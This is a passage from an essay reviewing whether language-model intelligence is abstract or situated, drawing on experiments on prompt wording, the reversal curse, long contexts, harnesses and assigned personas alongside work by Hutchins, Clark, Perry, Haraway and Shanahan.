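The scoring method may explain some of the remaining difference. Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely but accepted an answer only if its letter was inside a particular tag. If a row of quotation marks led a model to leave out the tag, a right answer would have counted as wrong. Their results do not show how often this happened.

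An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose the model in the earlier example had answered question A correctly only in the first wording and question B only in the second. Its accuracy would be 50% in both wordings, so comparing these averages would show no sensitivity to wording. But each question would also average 50% across the two wordings, so wording would account for the entire variance of 0.25.

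Hua and colleagues found something like this. Human markers examined Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions of the instructions. On GPQA Diamond only 52% did, so the model's success on almost half of the questions depended on the version. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling is an unlikely explanation.

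Randomness matters a lot in ordinary use. Subasic and colleagues ran their judges five times with identical instructions. Agreement was 0.89 with almost no randomness in the choice of tokens, but 0.39 at a more usual setting, about the same as the effect of rewording. Anyone who rewords a question to a chatbot and gets a different answer should therefore try repeating the first version before concluding that the wording caused the difference.

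### Changed numbers and small kiwis

An earlier dispute involved changes closer to the reasoning itself. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which they might have seen in training, but the strongest models' scores changed little. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%.

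The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%, while the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by over 65%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason logically.

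The results for changed names and numbers were weaker than they looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did as well on the new problems as on the originals when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

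Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant clauses, but *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a better-controlled version of that experiment. Adding a remark with no digits had no detectable effect, so the extra length was not the problem. A remark that contained a number but was unrelated to the calculation lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. A clause that contained the same number and seemed relevant lowered it by about one and a half to two times as much. The models were therefore responding to what the clause seemed to mean as well as to the digits.

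Newer models seem to cope with changed names. A pilot in *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced every symbol in 30 logic problems with an invented word such as "Blorp". GPT-5.2 solved two more problems than before and Gemini 3 two fewer. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but neither model's performance collapsed.

### Using context and being distracted by it

Prompt sensitivity supports the dependence claim, since performance varies with wording. It gives much less support to situated theorists' richer account of thinking, which draws on studies of people whose surroundings helped them with a task, as the cutting board helped the dieter. A typo or five quotation marks carry no information about the task, so a model that changes its answer because of them has failed to ignore something irrelevant.

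Many of these effects are systematic rather than random noise. Typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, so the model receives a different input from the one a human reader recognises. An abstract theorist can say that the model's ability is intact and only the input is damaged. The programming test fits this explanation, since the logic could be sound even when the code did not run. The explanation works less well when a harmless change to the instructions reverses a model's answer to a hard science question, because the model may have had only a weak grasp of the answer.

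People are also sensitive to wording, though much less than the models tested. Subasic and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators reduced their agreement by about 0.1. For the model judges, the reduction was about 0.5.

The kiwi problem is better evidence for situated cognition than the typos. School problems seldom mention a number that pupils don't need, so using every number is a good habit there. Readers are also usually right to assume that a writer mentions a detail, such as the small kiwis, for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models had learned such habits from problems containing only necessary information. If so, the mistake fits the organisation claim, because a method that worked in a familiar setting failed in a slightly different one. But the researchers did not vary the models' training data, so this explanation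 remains a guess.

These results give little support to the constitution claim, which implies that scores in one setting should predict little about scores in another. On ARC-Challenge, models kept nearly the same order across 12 sets of instructions once researchers marked the answers properly. This is only a mild test, because every version put the same questions to the same models and gave them nothing new to consult. Changing the documents and tools available to a model would alter its circumstances much more than rewording a question.

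## The same model with different information and tools

Suppose a file contains one of eight equally likely codes, and someone asks a language model which one it is. If the model cannot open the file, it has a one in eight chance of being right, however much it reasons. A model with the same weights and access to the file only has to read it, which takes almost no reasoning.

This example is compatible with both views, since nobody thinks a person or a machine can work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning alone. Cases are more revealing when the model already has the information, but its success depends on where that information is or how the model accesses it.

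### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people. Some sentences gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others gave the description first, such as one that identified the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* as Uriah Hawthorne. The researchers wrote 30 versions of each sentence but always kept the name and description in the same order.

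After training on sentences with the description first, the largest model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences with the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0% of the time. When given a description it had seen only after a name, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

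The models could answer questions in either direction when the sentence was in the context window, so they did understand that such sentences work both ways. But they could use the fact in only one direction when they had to recall it from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name their parents 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This result is less conclusive because the researchers asked the reverse question only about pairs GPT-4 had already got right, they could not inspect its training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

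On the abstract view, reasoning should use a stored fact in the same way whichever part of it a question starts from. But Vera and Simon compare memory to an indexed encyclopedia, which suggests a reply. An encyclopedia may mention Tom Cruise's mother in his entry but have no entry for her, so a reader who looks her up won't find the fact even though the encyclopedia contains it.

### The reversal curse in recent models

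Recent models have much less trouble with reversals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model held a fact at all by giving it the text leading up to the fact in the original article and asking it to supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held between 95% and 98% of the facts.

The researchers then asked about the facts each model held. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and 74% of reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When it could write out its reasoning first, the gap between the two types of question shrank from 9 points to 2.

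In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the link in both directions and only have difficulty recalling it. But a model could also choose correctly using only the forward link. With "Oasis" among the options, it can start from Oasis and arrive at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) describe a model using a similar workaround in its reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers about them. It became about as good at combining two facts (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded) as a model with all the facts in its context window. Pure reversals were harder. The model scored well above chance by proposing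 possible answers and checking each one in the direction it had learned, but it often made mistakes in the checking. A model with the facts in its context window still did much better.

Other researchers have tried to remove the problem during training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that seem useless, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. These raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%, although the data contained no reversed facts.

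They explain why with a one-layer network whose knowledge is a table of numbers, one for each step from a name in the question to a name in the answer. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the number for the step from Alice to Bob, but leaves every woman equally likely to be Bob's wife. The extra sentences raise the numbers for the steps from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits all the sentences (the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a table's size and complexity), and in that table the number for the step from Bob to Alice is higher too. The proof makes the idealised assumption that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

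Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied a different remedy, training the model to fill in hidden words. It worked only if training sometimes hid the first-named item, so that the model had to predict Alice from Bob. Otherwise, accuracy on reversals was 0%. The internal activity for a fact and for its reverse also stayed far apart, as if the model stored them separately. The models were small, and the tests could detect only simple (linear) relations between the two.

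The reversal curse is good evidence for the organisation claim because it shows that a model can store a fact in a form tied to how it learned it. Calderon and colleagues found a related effect with obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Not every feature of the original text matters, since keeping a question close to Wikipedia's wording made no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons. A model can also often work around the tie to the learning context. In models built for reasoning, written reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not directly recall.

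### Documents and long contexts

A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping facts outside the weights. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and copies them into the context window. The model can then use the facts more flexibly than if it had learned them in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares models given facts in the prompt with models finetuned on the same facts. Performance on syllogisms was much better with the facts in the prompt, but the advantage was smaller for reversals with nonsense words.

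A model can have a passage in its context window and still use it poorly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests of models on questions about documents they were given. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, performance fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models, and only one model showed no decline. Much of the decline came from questions about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B invented answers to 42% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

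Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, went up to a million tokens. Their measure is an average over lengths that double from 8,000 tokens upwards. For neighbouring lengths ℓᵢ and ℓᵢ₊₁ with scores sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, it is

average score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ)(sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

Each length is double the one before, so the last step, from about half a million tokens to a million, makes up half of the total. An overall score built from such averages fell by a mean of 24.3% across 26 models when the researchers extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and one version of GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, lost 60.5%.

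The losses also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding particular items in the text fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Some of the decline happened because the researchers cut the middle out of texts that were too long for a model's context window, which removed some of the evidence.

Other experiments test whether models can use a passage once they have found it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy in five models fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even though the models could find everything they needed. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem helped, perhaps because this turned a long problem into a short one.

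Tests from October 2026 suggest that newer models have similar difficulties. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly stable up to 128,000 tokens, but models got steadily worse at tracking something through a long series of changes, where missing one change is enough to make the answer wrong. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 used a sentence least when it was near the middle of the text, even in texts of 16,000 tokens or fewer. The strongest models also decline. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 for tracing connections through a network described in 256,000 tokens, and 79.4 at a million.

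These results support the dependence claim, but they resemble the effects of typos more than the reversal curse, because the surrounding text interferes with a task the model can do. Most people would also do worse if the same evidence were buried in several thousand pages, and an abstract theorist can attribute the limit to attention rather than reasoning ability.

### Answering exam questions with a search engine

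Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Anthropic has reported scores for several models with and without tools. A page summarizing the results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, covers Claude Mythos Preview, and the online wiki jc-aiwiki gives the figures for two later models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
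| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

People discuss the exam's questions online, so web search could make the exam like the eight-code example. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to review every transcript for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. The gain also doesn't come from information alone, because the model could run programs and the harness regularly condensed the model's context so that it could work through up to three million tokens.

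The tools helped, but changing the model mattered about as much. Mythos 5 without tools did slightly better than Opus 4.8 with them. The scores without tools also roughly predicted the scores with tools. Opus 4.8 came last both times, and the two Mythos models were 2.2 points apart without tools and almost tied with tools. These results count somewhat against the constitution claim, but three closely related models from one company are a weak test.

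Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, with no map or navigation aids. It also reports that letting the models keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as Opus 4.8's, but it does not give the absolute gains. A stronger model may need less help with what it can do itself but make better use of good resources.

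### One model in several harnesses

Programmers commonly assume that a model works best in its maker's own harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested this on 80 programming tasks he kept private so that models could not have seen them in training. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on them, each in its maker's harness and in a generic one. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) looks at a similar comparison of newer models by the software company Ramp. The table includes Arjmandi's results and a selection of Ramp's.

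| Model | Source | Maker's harness | Generic harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Arjmandi | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Arjmandi | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | micjm | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | micjm | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Muse Wonder | micjm | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | micjm | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | micjm | 52.4% | 42.6% |

If the organisation claim is right, a model should do better with the tools it was trained with than with others. Arjmandi found no such advantage on average, although his sample was too small to rule out a difference of several points. The results for Opus 4.8 also varied by task. In Anthropic's harness, Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse on changes to existing software and 23.7 points better on contest problems. He divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs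 to be tested in a new experiment.

In Ramp's data, two OpenAI models did have a home advantage of nearly 10 points. This was enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-6.1 Terra beat Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each used its maker's harness but lost by 10.6 in the generic one. The blog's title suggests that the smartest models depend least on their harness. The results for Fable 5.2 fit this, but Muse Wonder and Terra score almost the same on the intelligence index that micjm uses, and only Terra did much worse in the generic harness. These models also had the most extreme results in a larger set, so chance may have exaggerated the differences.

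Many comparisons do not account for how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes an experiment at Shandong University that measured this variation. The researchers ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 tasks. Anthropic's elaborate Claude Code and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent had equivalent success rates, to within five points, while the third harness did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed whether an agent solved a problem in a median of 13% of cases, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many.

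Costs and token use varied much more than success. In the Shandong experiment, costs differed by up to a factor of three. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) compared two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses. Success differed by 0 to 8 points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

Some reported effects are far larger. Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, collects tests in which GLM-5.2 solved between 23.2% and 52.4% of tasks depending on the harness, and GLM 5.1 went from 19.1% to 73.4% when it had a full rather than a minimal set of connections to its software tools. The ranking of harnesses for one model was almost unrelated to the ranking for another, with a correlation of −0.05, so no harness was best for every model. This does not by itself show that the ranking of the models changed between harnesses.

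Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models and harnesses the testers chose. *Harnesses pay where models vary*, a blog post from October 2026, reports a small experiment by Naresh Jain that changed only the harness. He had each model build the same web service ten times with detailed specifications and automatic checks and ten times without them, then marked the results with 178 hidden tests. GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten attempts either way, and the extra harness only made it use about ten times as many tokens. A cheaper model succeeded in three of ten attempts without the extra harness and in all ten with it. The specifications included worked examples of how to handle failures, so the cheaper model received information as well as checks.

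For strong models in adequate harnesses, then, a score in one harness is usually a good guide to the score in another, which is evidence against the constitution claim. The evidence is limited because all adequate harnesses give a model much the same access, letting it read files, edit them and run programs. Even the best model would have to guess the code if it couldn't see the files.

### The ship's crew and Otto's notebook

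Situated theorists can accept all these figures and still ask which system produced them. In the 1990s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a crew navigated the USS Palau. Some crew members took bearings on landmarks, others passed on and recorded the numbers, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. If a lighthouse is due north and a water tower due east, the ship is where a line running south from the lighthouse meets a line running west from the tower. The plotter can find that point by drawing the lines on the chart, without doing any trigonometry.

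Hutchins argued that the crew and its instruments do the computing together, and that together they have abilities no single member has. His approach, distributed cognition, studies how information changes form as it moves between people and tools. A coding agent can be studied the same way. The model writes a change, a program tests it, and any error message enters the context window and affects the next change.

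Golev's results give this approach some support. Each harness tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. Agents in Goose mostly made reasoning errors, those in OpenHands failed to check their work or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode got stuck in idle loops. An engineer who studied only the models would miss this pattern. But a defender of the abstract view could reply that a bad harness doesn't make a model less intelligent, just as bad brakes don't make someone a worse driver.

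The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the theory of the extended mind in 1998. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, the theory differs from distributed cognition in that it starts from the individual and asks when an outside resource becomes part of that person's cognitive system. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells Clark and Chalmers's example of two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that both already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they checked.

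The extended mind argument depends on what a resource does rather than where it is, as *Embodying Bounded Rationality* explains. A model's file of notes can be compared to Otto's notebook and its weights to Inga's memory, though experiments show that the two work differently. A model whose notes say that A is B can also infer that B is A, which it may fail to do if it learned the fact in training. However, it may overlook a note in the middle of a long file. Supporters of the extended mind can reply that notes and weights need to play only roughly the same role, as paper and human memory do.

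It is also unclear whose mind a harness would extend. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On that view, a language model can become part of a person's mind, but a harness cannot extend a model's mind, because a model is not an organism. The article challenges this restriction and proposes that machines could be at the centre of an extended system, with people among the resources they use.

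According to what You On AI Field Guide's *Andy Clark* calls the coupling-constitution objection, a cause of thinking need not be part of it. This clearly applies to the file with the code, which is indispensable to the right answer, but which few people would say does any thinking. An extended-mind theorist can agree, because the model looks at the file only once, whereas Otto relies on his notebook constantly. Notes that a model writes, rereads and revises over several days are a better candidate for being part of a mind. Yet supporters of embedded cognition, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes it, accept that thinking depends heavily on such resources and still deny that they are literally part of the mind. A harness experiment cannot show which position is right, since both predict that removing the notes will hurt performance.

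Clark applied his theory to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that combine biological and other resources, and that recognising this should change how people see the dangers and benefits of AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information "counts as part of your extended mind" if it is properly integrated with what the biological core knows. He expects more personalised AI to make this routine. His argument is about people who use AI, so it provides little evidence about whether a model's own intelligence includes its tools.

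### Choosing what to look up

Proponents of the abstract view can explain most of this evidence by saying that any capable reasoner does better with better data. Reliable witnesses help a detective solve more cases, but they don't make her more intelligent. On this view, a fair test gives every model the same information and compares what they do with it.

Finding information also takes skill, and part of that skill does not depend on the subject. Suppose a model cannot open the file but can ask yes-or-no questions of someone who has. Asking about the eight codes one at a time takes about 4.4 questions on average. Asking each time whether the code is in one half of the remaining possibilities always takes three, because 2³ = 8. With 1,024 codes, asking one at a time takes about 512 questions on average, while halving takes 10. Halving works equally well for codes, suspects or engine faults,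 so it is an example of what an abstract theorist means by a general ability.

Anthropic's experiment with notes supports this reply. Both models could keep the same kind of file, but it improved Fable 5's performance three times as much, so the benefit depended on what the model wrote down and how it later used its notes, as well as on having the file.

A situated theorist can answer that people rarely search eight equally likely possibilities with the help of a perfectly informed witness. Lave's shopper could decide how many apples to buy because she knew her children, her refrigerator and the shop. A coding agent's ability to know where to look may likewise depend on knowing a particular set of tools. If the skill were fully general, it should work as well in one harness as in another. Fable 5.2's performance held up when the harness changed, but GPT-6.1 Terra solved about one-seventh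 fewer tasks in the generic harness than in its own.

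## Assigned roles, points of view and social surroundings

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

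Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. But he lacked the belief "I am making a mess". His name can't replace "I" in that belief. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would lead him to check his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which also contains "I".

Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs." He imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. Both would mark the same sentences as true, so a complete list of facts about the wilderness would not settle their disagreement.

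Some philosophers deny that these beliefs are special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion" (quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*). Ordinary names cause a similar problem, since someone can believe that Clark Kent is in the room without believing that Superman is. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that some indexicals are essential in his sense. The example of the campers suggests why. No printed sentence could tell every reader where he or she is standing, although a longer book could tell them all that Clark Kent is Superman.

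### A model without a clock

A language model asked for today's date is in much the same position as the campers. Its weights may hold an excellent record of recent history, but they are the same whatever day it is used. If two people ask the same question, one in March and one in October, with nothing else in the context window, the model receives the same input and assigns the same probabilities to the same answers. Whichever date is most probable is therefore wrong on at least one of those days. Better reasoning could only help the model estimate the date, for instance from when its training data ends and how long models usually stay in use, or answer "I don't know".

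The harness usually addresses this by putting the date in the prompt. This resembles giving a model access to the file with the code, but the model also has to recognise that date as today's, when the same prompt may contain an email from March and a news article from 2019. In a similar example from Perry, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it is noon now.

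Someone who thinks intelligence is abstract can accept all of this. A general reasoner needs to know where and when it is in order to act, but it can use that information the same way everywhere.

### Nagel and Haraway

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asked how a person can combine their own standpoint with an objective view of the world that includes them and that standpoint. He argued that we become more objective by forming a view that relies less on our own position. He thought this was worth doing, but that no objective view could be complete. A description from no standpoint could list Nagel among billions of people, but it would leave out what his experiences are like for him.

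Donna Haraway's essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988) is about how people produce knowledge, especially in science. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick" and argues that all knowledge comes from some embodied position, but she does not conclude that every position is equally good. She thinks being objective means admitting that one's view is partial and taking responsibility for it. Nagel regards detachment as a real achievement with limits, but Haraway thinks claiming complete detachment is a way of hiding one's position.

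None of this shows that a different standpoint changes how well someone reasons. Researchers can test whether it does in a language model by assigning the model a role.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

Many developers begin a prompt with a role, or persona, such as "You are a lawyer". An early experiment seemed to show that this makes a model more accurate. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave the small model Vicuna-13B the MMLU test of academic subjects and asked which answer it would choose if it were a particular expert. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still in an unrelated one.

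This comparison was mainly between roles, since even the neutral condition assigned one, such as "student" or "average person". The results could therefore mean that a suitable role helps or that an unsuitable one hurts.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared 162 roles with a no-role baseline on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine open-weight models. None of the roles did significantly better than the baseline. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others, which agrees with the earlier study, but the difference has little practical importance.

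Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers. Picking this way would help even a system that only guesses. With four options and ten independent guesses, such a system has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being right at least once. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, they often did no better than choosing at random.

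In more recent work, expert roles lowered accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), a study of six open-weight models, reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, it identified 1 + 1 as the only roll that falls short and correctly answered 35/36. When assigned the role of a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and answered incorrectly.

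Assigned roles helped on some written tasks, which another model scored out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information but fell by 0.65 for programming. In models trained on another model's reasoning traces, even irrelevant roles improved performance in reasoning, programming and science. Hu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the longer prompt rather than the expertise it describes.

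Assigning a role also changes the wording of the prompt, which can itself affect answers. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes a control in which the model receives many paraphrases of "helpful assistant". If calling the model an engineer changes its answers no more than these paraphrases do, there is no reason to attribute the change to the engineer's point of view.

### Depth, attention and opinion

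Accuracy on multiple-choice questions measures only part of what a role does, because people who ask a chatbot to answer as a cardiologist may want a cardiologist's priorities as well as correct facts. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and wrote a version of each without the role. They also added instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. A language model used checklists to judge most other qualities of the responses.

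The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of their eight models, in percentage points.

| Model | Checkable instructions | Correctness in the subject | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 |

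All eight models followed instructions much less reliably when given a role. The gain in depth was less widespread, with almost none for Llama and a slight loss for Claude. The correctness scores measure something different from the MMLU results, though the two seem to conflict. An MMLU question has one right option, whereas a long answer can satisfy more items on a checklist by covering more of the subject. Some of the differences may also come from the course each conversation took, because the conversations ran for several turns and a simulated user responded to what the model wrote.

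A role can also change which details a model mentions. Salewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe 196 kinds of car without naming them, then had an image-recognition system match photographs to the descriptions. The system matched them correctly about 4% of the time when ChatGPT answered as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it answered as a 20-year-old. Descriptions ChatGPT gave as a car mechanic worked about twice as well as those it gave as a bird expert. ChatGPT's weights were the same throughout, so when it answered as a two-year-old, it left out details it could have mentioned.

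Roles also introduced stereotypes. ChatGPT's descriptions of both birds and cars worked better when it answered as a white person than as a black person, though neither role contains information about birds or cars.

A model's accuracy can also depend on who is asking. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports tests in which the prompt described the asker. On a set of biomedical questions, models lost up to 55% of their original accuracy when the description had nothing to do with the subject, while a relevant description improved the results of almost all of them. The irrelevant descriptions may have distracted the models, much as unnecessary numbers did in the kiwi problem. But a model might also simplify its answer when the asker seems to be from outside the field, which would be sensible in conversation but could lower its test score.

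Questions of opinion often have no correct answer, so assigning a role cannot make a model's answers to them more accurate. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers to subjective questions varied with wording and even between identical runs. On average, though, the models expressed similar values, and most were further from the nearest national group than any two national groups were from each other. Of 21 models examined more closely, 11 varied less than any national group did.

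Haraway's argument fits these results better than the idea of a neutral default does. A model without an assigned role still expresses fairly definite values acquired in training. But this finding concerns only values, and a model with unusual values can still reason equally well about any subject.

### Playing a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. The network can continue almost any kind of dialogue, and the helpful assistant is one of many characters it can produce. If a model trained on text up to 2021 names France as the football world champions after Argentina has won the 2022 World Cup, then on their account it is playing a knowledgeable person in 2021.

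They also describe a guessing game in which the model claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, but the model may not have chosen one and only needs to continue as if it had. A reasoning model could first write an object in its trace, and could then stick to it as long as the trace stayed in the context window.

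This account would explain why roles can lower scores so much but raise them so little. A model playing a two-year-old can leave out most of what it knows about cars. Playing a mechanic can bring out knowledge that a plain question would not, but it cannot supply facts that are in neither the model's weights nor its context window.

The science fiction author Ted Chiang uses a similar idea to argue that chatbots are not conscious. In his example, described in Toohey's (2026) *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, a model continues a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and nobody thinks it has brought either man to life. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead a chatbot and a user, and a human types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar. Even if he is right, a fictional character can do arithmetic correctly, so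 his argument doesn't settle how intelligent the system is.

### One model and many conversations

The philosopher Tim Crane doubts that language models have a point of view at all. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he endorses the interviewer's summary of his argument. On this view, something must be an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single one, to have a mind. But hundreds of thousands of people may be using the same model at once, and it answers them from many different perspectives. If one person produced all that text, we would suspect a breakdown. Crane concludes that it is hard to see how such a system could have a single perspective.

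One reply is that he is looking for the point of view in the wrong place. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), David Chalmers has considered several candidates for what people talk to when they use a chatbot, including the model itself and the hardware that runs it. He favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, listed by Bay Area Science (2026), compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. On this view, a thousand simultaneous conversations involve a thousand entities, and none has to reconcile what it writes with what the others write.

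In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) develop a related view in response to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch noted that successive replies in one conversation may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, and argued that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so it can persist when the hardware changes.

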